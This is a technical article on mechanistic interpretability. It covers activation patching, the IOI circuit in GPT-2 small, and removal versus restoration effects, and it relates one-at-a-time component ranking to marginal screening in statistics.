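# Marginal and joint importance: identifying which model components implement a behavior

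## What it means to find the components behind a behavior

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that explains what a neural network does by analyzing its internal computation. Researchers studying language models often start with a single behavior, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and look for the parts of the network that produce it. They commonly change one part at a time, measure how much the behavior changes, and keep the parts with the largest effects. Statisticians use the same shortcut, called marginal screening, to pick relevant variables out of large datasets, and they have worked out conditions under which it keeps every relevant one. How much we can trust a list of parts found this way depends on whether the network meets similar conditions.

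### Components and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream. At first the vector encodes only the token and its position. Each layer then reads the stream and adds to it. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and MLP layers, which are small feed-forward networks, transform the information at one position. If x<sub>i</sub> is the stream entering layer i, then

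x<sub>i+1</sub> = x<sub>i</sub> + (sum of the outputs of the heads in layer i) + (output of the MLP in layer i).

After the last layer, a normalization step and a matrix multiplication turn the stream into one number per vocabulary token, called the token's logit. A higher logit makes the token a more probable continuation.

Because the contributions add, each component's output reaches every later component directly, and a researcher can replace one contribution while leaving the others in the sum. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on separately: an attention head, an MLP layer, a learned feature, or a connection between two of these. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is the field's standard test model, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 in total. It has far more connections, also called edges. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491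 of them in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*.

### Activation patching

The best-studied behavior in GPT-2 small is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, scored the behavior by the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Over 100,000 such sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

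To find out whether a given head matters for this, researchers use activation patching:

1. Run the model on the normal ("clean") prompt and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on an altered prompt and save the activation of every component. Wang and colleagues put three unrelated names into the sentence, so that no name occurs twice and there is no single plausible indirect object.
3. Run the clean prompt again, overwrite the activation of one component with its saved value from the altered prompt, and let all later layers recompute.
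4. Subtract the new logit difference from the original one.

The result is the component's removal effect, the fall in the behavior's score when a replacement activation goes into an otherwise normal run. The experiment also works in the other direction. A researcher can run the altered prompt, insert one component's clean activation, and measure how much of the behavior comes back, which gives the restoration effect. Writing Y for the score,

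removal effect = Y(clean prompt) − Y(clean prompt, component from altered run)

restoration effect = Y(altered prompt, component from clean run) − Y(altered prompt).

Many papers call the first operation noising and the second denoising. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as the current default for measuring importance and proves that the two operations estimate different quantities.

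Both measurements depend on the choice of altered prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that patching detects only components whose activity differs between the two prompts. If the altered prompt only makes Mary the giver and John the receiver, patching traces which name is the indirect object. It may miss heads that detect a repeated name in general, because a name repeats in both prompts. Changing all the names makes these heads detectable. Some researchers use no altered prompt and replace activations with zeros. Others replace them with an average over many prompts, as Wang and colleagues did whenever they removed whole groups of heads.

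### The IOI circuit and its heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that influence those heads, and so on toward the input. The 26 heads they ended with carry out a simple procedure: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The heads fall into seven groups. In the usual notation, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

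| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before and where |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, with the help of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Pass the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
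| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Affect the output mainly after the removal of the name movers; only four of the eight closely resemble them |

A circuit is a set of components like this one, together with the connections between them and the claim that they carry out the behavior. The most common test of that claim is circuit faithfulness, which measures how much of the behavior remains when a researcher replaces everything outside the circuit. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all heads outside their circuit with averages, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit alone reached 87% of the full model's performance. They left the MLP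 layers intact in this test, so the result concerns only attention heads. When they knocked out every MLP after the first, the model could not do the task at all.

Later work mostly uses a normalized version, because the scores of different tasks have different ranges. If m is the score with only the circuit intact, b the score of the whole model on clean prompts and b′ its score on altered prompts, then

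circuit faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′).

A value of 1 means the circuit scores as well as the whole model, and 0 means it scores no better than the model does on altered prompts. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that reach at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges.

### Scoring, ranking and keeping the top

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, through many rounds of experiment and interpretation. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, described a workflow common to such investigations. Researchers choose a behavior, a set of prompts and a score, decide how finely to divide the network, then patch repeatedly to remove whatever does not matter to the behavior. Software can do the last step. The simplest and most common method scores every component separately, averages each component's score over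 the prompts, ranks the components, and keeps the top k or all those above a threshold.

On the IOI task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of removing each of the 144 heads over 1,000 pairs of prompts. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 lowers the logit difference most, by 1.21, followed by induction head 5.5, at 1.08. The 26 highest-scoring heads include 19 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues named. The seven missing heads are four backup name movers, both negative name movers, and name mover 9.6, whose removal on its own raises the logit difference. Ranking by absolute size would recover the four of these with strongly negative scores, but would still miss three of the backups, whose scores are close to zero.

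The exact measurement takes little computation for heads but much more for edges. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) puts the requirement at two forward passes (runs of the model) per edge and prompt pair, or about 65 million passes for GPT-2 small and 1,000 pairs. Larger models have more edges, and each pass takes more computation.

Gradient methods avoid most of this expense. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed treating the model as locally linear. The gradient of the score with respect to an activation gives the rate at which the score changes as that activation moves, so multiplying it by the distance between the two saved activations predicts the result of patching:

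restoration effect ≈ (clean activation − altered activation) · (gradient on the altered prompt).

One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass give every quantity in this formula for every component. Nanda estimates that this makes it about 30,000 times faster to score each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the idea to connections. For an edge from component u to component v, it multiplies the change in u's output by the score's gradient at v's input. Researchers usually take that gradient on the clean prompt, so the product estimates the removal effect. The estimate fails where the score is flat around the clean activation, because the gradient there is near zero even if moving the activation all the way to its altered value would change the score a great deal. Hanna and colleagues therefore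 introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the two prompts' embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. Five points were enough in their experiments.

EAP-IG has since become a common default. It performed best on average in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task that opened the comparison to other research teams. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a typical recent application, scores edges with EAP-IG in four models and selects the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

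Gradient scores have their own errors, but better approximation would not remove every problem. In the benchmark, patching each edge exactly did not always beat the approximations. Mueller and colleagues offer two reasons. They had to use fewer prompts for the exact method, and an exact score still measures the effect of removing one edge at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

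### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians meet this task as variable selection. A response y, for example whether a tumor is of one type or another, may depend on any of p candidate variables, for example the activity of thousands of genes. In the linear model

y = β<sub>1</sub>X<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>X<sub>2</sub> + … + β<sub>p</sub>X<sub>p</sub> + noise,

the assumption is that nearly all the coefficients β are zero, and the task is to find the few that are not. Fan and Lv (2008), in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, studied the obvious shortcut: compute the correlation of each candidate with the response, rank the candidates by its size, and keep the top d. They called the procedure sure screening if the probability that every variable with a nonzero coefficient survives the cut tends to one as the data grow. *Ultrahigh dimensional variable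 selection* (2008) takes the idea beyond the linear model, ranking candidates by their "marginal utility", meaning how useful each one is as the only predictor.

The interpretability pipeline has the same form, with components in place of variables and removal effects in place of correlations. Sparsity seems a fair assumption there too, at least for narrow tasks. The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues kept 68 of about 32,000 edges for a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a span of years with a later year, although the count depends on the researcher's choice of threshold. Méloux and colleagues make the parallel with statistics explicit. In their account, the quantity of interest is a component's average effect over all prompts that elicit the behavior, but a researcher sees only a sample of those prompts.

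The parallel has limits. Interpretability researchers can intervene on any component, while statisticians often have only observations. A transformer is also not a linear model, and nothing in it corresponds exactly to a true coefficient that is either zero or nonzero. But the same reasoning applies to initial screening in both fields. Sure screening must keep every relevant variable, but it can keep irrelevant ones too, because a slower method can discard them later. Nanda similarly argues that when attribution patching is used only to suggest candidates for closer tests, missing an important component matters much more than including an unimportant one.

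### Marginal, conditional and joint importance

Marginal importance is a component's importance when no other component has been selected, removed or adjusted for. Single removal effects and simple correlations are both marginal. Conditional importance is a component's importance after a researcher has removed, or adjusted for, a stated set of other components. The two can differ widely. Backup name mover 10.2 has a removal effect of 0.05 in the intact model, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an effect of 0.31 after removing the three name movers.

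Joint importance is the effect of changing a set of components together, or the importance of each component in a model of the whole set, such as its coefficient in a regression that includes all the candidates. Adding up marginal scores does not give joint importance. The removal effects of the 26 IOI heads, measured one at a time, sum to 5.66, but replacing all 26 at once lowers the logit difference by 4.75.

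These distinctions matter because people use circuits to predict where a behavior will break and to monitor for it. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a circuit that relies on detecting repeated names should fail if the indirect object's name also occurs twice. On such sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. An explanation that omits some components gives wrong predictions wherever those components produce the behavior. Similarly, a monitor that reads only the listed components gives no warning when an unlisted one produces the behavior.

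Switching a behavior off is the most demanding use. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three name movers, the heads that most directly write the answer, and the logit difference fell by only 0.28 from 2.57, because backup heads made up most of the loss. Changing a behavior successfully also doesn't prove that the list of components is complete. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that such an experiment shows that a set of components is one way to control the behavior, but other pathways may be equally able to produce it.

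## Choosing which kind of importance to measure

Marginal, conditional and joint importance all come from the same kind of experiment, in which we leave some components alone, replace the activations of the rest, and record the score. Writing this experiment as a function shows what each measure compares and when two of them will give different results.

### One function behind all the measures

Let N be the set of all candidate components. For any subset S, let v(S) be the behavior's score when the components in S compute normally and all other candidates have their activations replaced. Then v(N) is the intact model's score and v(∅) is the score with every candidate replaced. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) defines essentially this function for neural networks. Game theorists have long studied functions of the same form,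 where S is a coalition of players and v(S) is its payoff.

Each measure is a difference between values of v:

- removal effect of i = v(N) − v(N without i)
- restoration effect of i = v({i}) − v(∅)
- conditional effect of i, after removing a set R = v(N without R) − v(N without R and i)
- joint effect of a set C = v(N) − v(N without C)
- average effect of i = the mean of v(S with i) − v(S) over subsets S of the other components.

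The average depends on how much weight each subset gets. Equal weights give the Banzhaf value, which is equivalent to flipping a fair coin for every other component to decide whether it stays. The Shapley value instead averages over all orders of switching the components on one by one. With n components, a subset S of the other components then has weight |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, so each subset size gets the same total weight.

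The formula for restoration matches the patching experiment exactly only if the components work in parallel. In a real network, a component's clean activation already reflects the contributions of earlier components, and inserting it changes what later components compute. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into the answer. Restoring the neuron alone brings back the whole behavior because its clean activation already includes the effect of the head's output. Restoring the head alone has no effect, yet removing either one breaks the behavior.

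### Splitting a joint effect into parts

Write D(C) for the joint effect of removing C. It always splits into single removal effects plus interactions:

D(C) = (sum of single effects) + (sum of pair terms) + (sum of triple terms) + …

The term for a group T adds and subtracts the joint effects of all its subgroups R:

I(T) = Σ<sub>R⊆T</sub> (−1)<sup>|T|−|R|</sup> D(R).

For a pair, this gives the interaction I(A,B) = D(A,B) − D(A) − D(B). For a triple, it gives the joint effect minus the three pair effects plus the three single effects. This is a Möbius transform. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) notes that any function of subsets has such an expansion, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the version for activation patching.

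In their measurements on the year-span task in GPT-2 small, removing MLP 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and removing MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, for a sum of 0.891. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, so the interaction is 0.216. Equivalently, the conditional effect of MLP 2 after MLP 1 is removed is 0.733, compared with 0.517 in the intact model.

The number of terms doubles with each added component. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 325 pair terms and about 67 million interaction terms in all. The sum of all the interaction terms is easy to compute, because it equals the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects: 4.75 − 5.66 = −0.91. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris recommend comparing the joint effect with the sum of the single effects as a check that takes little compute, but warn that a match can also mean that large interactions cancel. They add that a researcher who does not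 measure interactions is assuming they are zero.

That assumption can even give an effect the wrong sign. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treated all heads outside the IOI circuit as one group. Removing this group lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been removed.

High-order terms are also hard to estimate. A ten-component term combines 1,024 measurements, so if these have independent errors of equal size, the term's error is 32 times that of a single measurement. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, attribute the failure of an earlier Möbius-based method to this noise amplification. They instead use a Fourier expansion, whose basis functions are orthogonal.

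### Two components under five rules

Two components, A and B, are enough to show how the measures differ. Each equals 1 when in place and 0 when replaced, and the score Y follows one of five rules. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for A and the second is for B.

| Rule for Y | Removal effect | Restoration effect | Average over random half-subsets | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
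| A + B | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A AND B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| A OR B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | +1 |
| A XOR B (exactly one in place) | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 2A − 1.5AB | 0.5, −1.5 | 2, 0 | 1.25, −0.75 | 0.5 | +1.5 |

Removal starts with both components in place and takes one away. Under OR, the other still produces the full score, so both removal effects are zero. Restoration starts with both components replaced. Under AND, restoring either one alone has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this asymmetry and how it arises in transformers, where a later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like AND, and redundant heads behave like OR.

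The AND problem is familiar from medicine. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins can affect the disease alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works.

Averaging over random subsets detects both AND and OR, but it gives them the same scores, so it cannot distinguish components that are both needed from components where either one is enough. It does not detect XOR, because A raises the score when B is absent and lowers it by the same amount when B is present, which averages to zero. Removal effects detect XOR, but they are negative, so a signed ranking puts A and B at the bottom.

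In the last row, B has no effect alone but cancels three quarters of A's contribution when both are present. So restoration gives B a score of zero, and removal gives A a score of 0.5, a quarter of what A contributes by itself.

### Averages over random subsets

The coin can also be biased, so that each other component stays in place with probability p. The average effect of A is then p under AND, 1 − p under OR and 1 − 2p under XOR. This average is the removal effect at p = 1, the restoration effect at p = 0 and the Banzhaf value at p = ½. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) analyzes this family of averages. Averaging over all values of p gives the Shapley value, which, like the Banzhaf value, is zero for XOR.

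The choice of p should therefore fit the intended use. Shah and colleagues replaced only 5–10% of components at a time, which keeps their scores close to the behavior of the intact model. Even in this range, the effects of removing single components predicted outputs poorly. When they replaced a random 5% of the components in an image classifier, the sums of the single effects had a correlation of 0.34 with the true outputs, compared with 0.65 for additive scores fitted to random subsets.

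The Banzhaf and Shapley values diverge for larger groups. Suppose the score is 1 only when ten components are all present, and 0 otherwise. Each component then matters only when the other nine are present. The Banzhaf calculation includes each of those nine with probability 1/2, so the component's Banzhaf value is 1/512, or about 0.002. Its Shapley value is 0.1. Both values are the same if any one of the ten components is enough for a score of 1. A large group of perfect substitutes can therefore appear near the bottom of a Banzhaf ranking.

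The reason is visible when the Möbius expansion starts from v(∅) and adds components, instead of starting from v(N) and removing them. Each group G then has a term θ<sub>G</sub>, and v(S) is the sum of the terms of all groups inside S. For component i,

Banzhaf value = Σ<sub>G containing i</sub> 2<sup>1−|G|</sup> θ<sub>G</sub>

Shapley value = Σ<sub>G containing i</sub> θ<sub>G</sub> / |G|.

The Shapley value splits each group's term equally among its members, so the values of all components add up to v(N) − v(∅). Banzhaf values need not have this sum. *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) uses these expansions to value items in a memory, but one of its observations also applies to model components. If no group of two or more has a nonzero term, every weighted average of this kind gives the same score, so the choice between measures matters only when components interact.

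Calculating the averages exactly requires v for every subset, which is feasible for very small problems. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides one attention head's importance among its three input channels (queries, keys and values), which takes eight combinations. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> combinations, so researchers must estimate the averages from samples.

### Removal, restoration and the rest of the model

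Most circuit studies compute one single-component score and leave the other out. Vaidyanathan and colleagues worked out how far apart the two can be. Whichever component M a researcher replaces, other information still reaches the later layers around it, through the residual stream and the other heads of the same layer. They call these routes the bypass. M and its bypass behave like A and B in the table, and the four combinations of clean and altered states give

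removal effect = restoration effect + INT

INT = Y(clean) − Y(altered, M clean) − Y(clean, M altered) + Y(altered).

INT is the mediated interaction, a quantity from epidemiology. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, list it as one of the four parts of a total effect and use hypothetical medical examples to distinguish it from pure mediation. INT is positive when both M and the bypass are needed (AND) and negative when either is enough (OR), which is the opposite of the signs in the interaction column above.

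Its size depends on curvature. Let δ<sub>M</sub> be the change in M's output between the two prompts, δ<sub>B</sub> the change in what the bypass carries, and Ψ the function that turns the resulting residual stream into a score. The removal effect is the change in Ψ as M moves by δ<sub>M</sub> with the bypass in its clean state. The restoration effect is the change for the same move with the bypass in its altered state. INT is the difference between these two changes, so it depends on the second derivatives of Ψ:

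INT = δ<sub>M</sub><sup>⊤</sup> H̄ δ<sub>B</sub>, and |INT| ≤ ‖δ<sub>M</sub>‖ ‖δ<sub>B</sub>‖ max ‖∇²Ψ‖.

Here ∇²Ψ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, and H̄ is its average over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. INT is zero, however far apart the prompts are, if Ψ is linear (up to a constant) in that region or if the effects of M and the bypass are additive.

The formula also explains why interactions are hard to detect with similar prompts. Halving both δ<sub>M</sub> and δ<sub>B</sub> roughly halves the removal and restoration effects but cuts INT to about a quarter, so the two effects agree almost perfectly when the prompts are similar enough.

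Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern when they ranked all attention heads by each score and computed the rank correlation:

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement (one word changes between singular and plural) | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, swapping the names | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year in a span | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
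| IOI, replacing all names with three unrelated ones | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, replacing all names with three unrelated ones | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year in a span | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Agreement between the scores is therefore weak evidence that either one identifies the whole mechanism. The two rankings nearly match on the IOI task with swapped names, but the removal ranking leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26 because a name still repeats in both prompts.

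When the altered prompt uses three unrelated names, neither ranking is better in every respect. Name mover 9.9 comes first by restoration and twelfth by removal. But the restoration ranking excludes eight of the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads, all of which the removal ranking includes. The altered prompt contains no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads provides little information that later heads can use.

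Some benchmarks cannot reveal whether a method misses interactions. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from small programs with a tool called Tracr, because the correct circuit is known in advance. In 99 of 129 such models, INT was practically zero for every component and input pair. A method that ignores interactions can therefore do well on these models and still fail on a trained language model.

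### What to put in a component's place

So far v(S) has left open what "replaced" means, and each choice defines a different function. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave this choice implicit, along with the choice of score and of reference data. The main options are:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of prompts.
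- Resample ablation uses its activation on another prompt, drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation uses its activation on a matched altered prompt, as in the IOI experiments.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that damages the model's predictions least.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero has no special meaning to the network. A component's output consists of an average part, which is the same on every prompt, and a part that varies. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. Mean-ablating a head that writes the same vector on every prompt therefore has no effect, even if later layers depend on that vector and zeroing it ruins the output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) deliberately uses zero ablation to see what happens when a group of heads is completely off, and does not treat the result as an exact estimate of what the heads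 contribute.

Ablations also differ in strength. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) measures the dose of each replacement on a scale where +1 is the component's clean value, −1 is its value on a prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is the midpoint. If a neuron has values 6 and 2 on two such prompts, setting it to zero on the first gives a dose of −2, well past its value for the opposite answer. If its values are 1 and −1, setting it to zero gives a dose of 0, which only erases the distinction between the prompts. A ranking by zero ablation would compare these two neurons as if they had been ablated with equal strength.

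*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage from ablating a component. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried, and only this damage reflects the component's importance. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value itself, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put later layers into states that never arose in training.

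Li and Janson's remedy, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest expected loss, which they find by gradient descent. No replacement independent of the prompt can give a lower expected loss, because it is equivalent to a constant drawn at random, and the average loss over constants can't be lower than the loss from the best one. For the median head or MLP on the IOI task, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. They attribute the other methods' additional loss to spoofing.

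Optimal ablation's low loss is not evidence in itself, because the method minimizes loss by construction. The component rankings are more informative. Their rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Zero ablation therefore looks like the worst default, while the other methods mostly agree on the order of single components.

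Whole circuits are more sensitive to the choice of replacement. For circuits of 1,000 edges, each optimized for its own replacement, optimal ablation of everything outside the circuit gave 32% less loss than counterfactual ablation and 88% less than resampling. The choice of replacement probably also explains why two results for the IOI heads differ, although the experiments also used different samples. Removing everything outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 0.46 when Wang and colleagues substituted averages, and by 1.44 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues substituted activations from individual altered prompts.

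Optimal ablation is harder to use for joint measures because the best constants depend on which other components are missing, so v(S) needs a new optimization for each S. Li and Janson consider this intractable for searches that test many candidate circuits one by one. Counterfactual ablation avoids these optimizations, but someone has to construct the matched prompts, and for broad behaviors there may be no suitable match.

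### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the intact model need this component? | Removal effect | Components with a working substitute |
| Can this component bring the behavior back alone? | Restoration effect | Components that need a partner |
| Does this component take over after a particular failure? | Conditional effect | Failures that nobody has simulated |
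| Does removing this set switch the behavior off? | Joint effect | Which members of the set matter |
| What is each component's share of the total score? | Shapley value | Effects of opposite sign that average out |
| Which scores best predict the result of random removals? | Banzhaf value, or an average with a matching p | The same, and large groups of substitutes |

The Shapley and Banzhaf values can be used for prediction because, as Tsai and colleagues recall, both are coefficients of the best linear approximation to v, with different weights on the subsets. Whether a linear approximation is enough depends on the task. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) could remove more heads from a Llama model on a question-answering test when they modeled interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports comparable results without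 interactions when the aim was only to find five heads important for arithmetic problems.

Measuring both removal and restoration effects is better than measuring either alone, and it takes little compute. For 144 heads, it takes 290 forward passes per prompt pair, and every rule in the two-component table then produces a nonzero score for both components. With three components, both effects can be zero for every component. Suppose the score is 1 when at least two of the three are in place and 0 otherwise. Removing one component leaves the score at 1, and restoring only one leaves it at 0, so all six single-component effects are zero, even though removing any two components reduces the score from 1 to 0.

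## When scoring components one at a time recovers the whole set

Single-component scores fail on the two-out-of-three rule because its components interact. They can also fail without interactions, if the variables are correlated. Statisticians have analyzed this second failure for the linear model and know exactly which conditions let a one-at-a-time ranking find the right set. Networks are not linear models, but an experimenter who can switch components on and off at will can make some of these conditions true by design.

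### Sure independence screening

In the linear model, the response y is a weighted sum of p variables plus noise, and a variable is relevant if its coefficient β is not zero. Marginal regression fits y on each variable separately. Sure independence screening, the correlation ranking that Fan and Lv analyzed, is a version of this. It standardizes each variable to mean zero and standard deviation one, then sums the products of the variable's values and the corresponding values of y. This score is proportional to the variable's correlation with y. With n observations, Fan and Lv suggest keeping the n − 1 or n/log n variables with the largest absolute scores.

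The scoring takes about n × p multiplications, which is feasible even for hundreds of thousands of candidates. It also has a statistical rationale. When there are more variables than observations, ordinary regression has no unique solution, so statisticians often penalize large coefficients (ridge regression) to get a stable one. Fan and Lv show that the ridge ranking becomes the marginal ranking as the penalty grows without limit. Ranking by marginal scores is therefore an extreme case of ridge regression, in which all relations among the variables are ignored in exchange for less noise.

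Fan and Lv proved that the procedure has the sure screening property under three main conditions:

- Every nonzero coefficient is at least of order n<sup>−κ</sup>, with κ below 1/2. Sampling noise hides anything weaker.
- For every relevant variable, the covariance with y divided by the variable's own coefficient stays above a fixed positive constant in absolute value. If the relevant variables are uncorrelated, this ratio is 1.
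- The largest eigenvalue of the variables' covariance matrix grows no faster than n<sup>τ</sup>. This excludes cases in which a great many variables move together.

They also assume normally distributed noise and a symmetry property that normal variables have. Under these assumptions, if 2κ + τ < 1, a list of length n<sup>θ</sup>, with θ somewhat above 2κ + τ, keeps every relevant variable with probability approaching one. This holds even if the number of candidates grows exponentially with a power of n. Weaker signals and stronger collinearity require a longer list.

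The theorem doesn't limit how many irrelevant variables get onto the list, and they usually make up most of it. In one of Fan and Lv's simulations, with 1,000 candidates and 200 observations, a list of 50 contained all the relevant variables with high probability. With 20,000 candidates and 800 observations, the list needed about 500 to do so. For a leukemia dataset with 7,129 genes and 38 training patients, they kept about 20 genes by marginal score and reduced these to 16 with a penalized regression. The resulting model misclassified one of 34 test patients. The 16 genes predict well, but that doesn't show that they are the relevant ones.

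The second condition is the one that fails without warning. Fan and Lv simulated a response with three coefficients of 5 and a fourth of about −10.6, more than twice as large. They chose the correlations so that the fourth variable's own contribution exactly offset what it shared with the other three, which left it uncorrelated with y. With 1,000 candidates and up to 70 observations, screening did not keep all four variables in any of 200 datasets. With 100 candidates and a list of 69, it kept all four 74% of the time, not far from the 68% or so that chance would give if the first three always survived. (Screening repeatedly, each time on what the selected variables leave unexplained, kept all four every time.)

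The same risk exists wherever researchers test candidates separately. For example, researchers usually look for disease genes by comparing each gene's activity between two groups of patients. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (Fan and Lv, 2009) points out that this method is also a marginal ranking and can miss important genes.

### What a marginal score contains

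Genovese, Jin and Wasserman (2018), in *Revisiting Marginal Regression*, derive the exact content of a marginal score. Put the observations in a matrix X with one column per variable, and scale each column to length 1. Then C = X<sup>⊤</sup>X is the matrix of correlations between the variables. Without noise, y = Xβ, so the vector of marginal scores is

α = X<sup>⊤</sup>y = X<sup>⊤</sup>Xβ = Cβ.

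For a single variable this means

α<sub>j</sub> = β<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>k≠j</sub> C<sub>jk</sub>β<sub>k</sub>.

Each score is the variable's own coefficient plus a share of the coefficient of every variable it is correlated with. An irrelevant variable can therefore score high because it is correlated with relevant ones, and a relevant variable can score low because the shares from other variables offset its own coefficient.

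A threshold on |α| separates the two groups exactly when

largest |α<sub>j</sub>| among irrelevant variables < smallest |α<sub>j</sub>| among relevant variables.

Genovese and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for exact recovery when there is no noise. Screening requires a weaker condition because the list can include some irrelevant variables. If there are s relevant variables and the list has d places, up to d − s irrelevant variables can outscore the weakest relevant one without pushing it off the list.

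Even a relevant variable with a large coefficient can score zero. With two relevant variables and correlation r, the second score is β<sub>2</sub> + rβ<sub>1</sub>, which is zero whenever β<sub>2</sub> = −rβ<sub>1</sub>. Doubling both coefficients leaves it at zero. Genovese and colleagues show more generally that if the correlation matrix of the relevant variables is not diagonal, then for any minimum coefficient size, some set of coefficients above it gives a relevant variable a score of exactly zero.

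They warn against reading too much into this theorem, since it concerns the worst possible coefficients. If no score is zero, this exact cancellation has not happened. But in a sparse problem most candidates are irrelevant, and many of those will have scores near zero, so a researcher cannot tell from a near-zero score alone whether a variable is relevant.

Kazemitabar, Amini and Talwalkar (2019), in *On the support recovery of marginal regression*, get a more optimistic result by limiting how unequal the coefficients can be. Let R be the largest allowed ratio between two nonzero coefficients. If the relevant variables are correlated only in groups of at most r, marginal regression works with correlations within a group of up to about 1/(R(r − 1)), provided that correlations with irrelevant variables are small enough. This limit is 0.5 for groups of two with R = 2, and 0.025 for groups of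 five with R = 10. If the ratio can be arbitrarily large, marginal regression recovers the relevant variables for every choice of coefficients only when the variables are completely uncorrelated.

Noise adds a margin to the exact condition. Genovese and colleagues require the scores of relevant and irrelevant variables to differ by at least 2σ√(2 log p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the number of candidate variables. Because p enters only through its logarithm, the margin grows slowly as candidates are added. Going from the 144 heads of GPT-2 small to its 32,491 edges would take about twice as many observations if the noise and effect sizes stayed the same, though single edges probably have smaller effects than whole heads.

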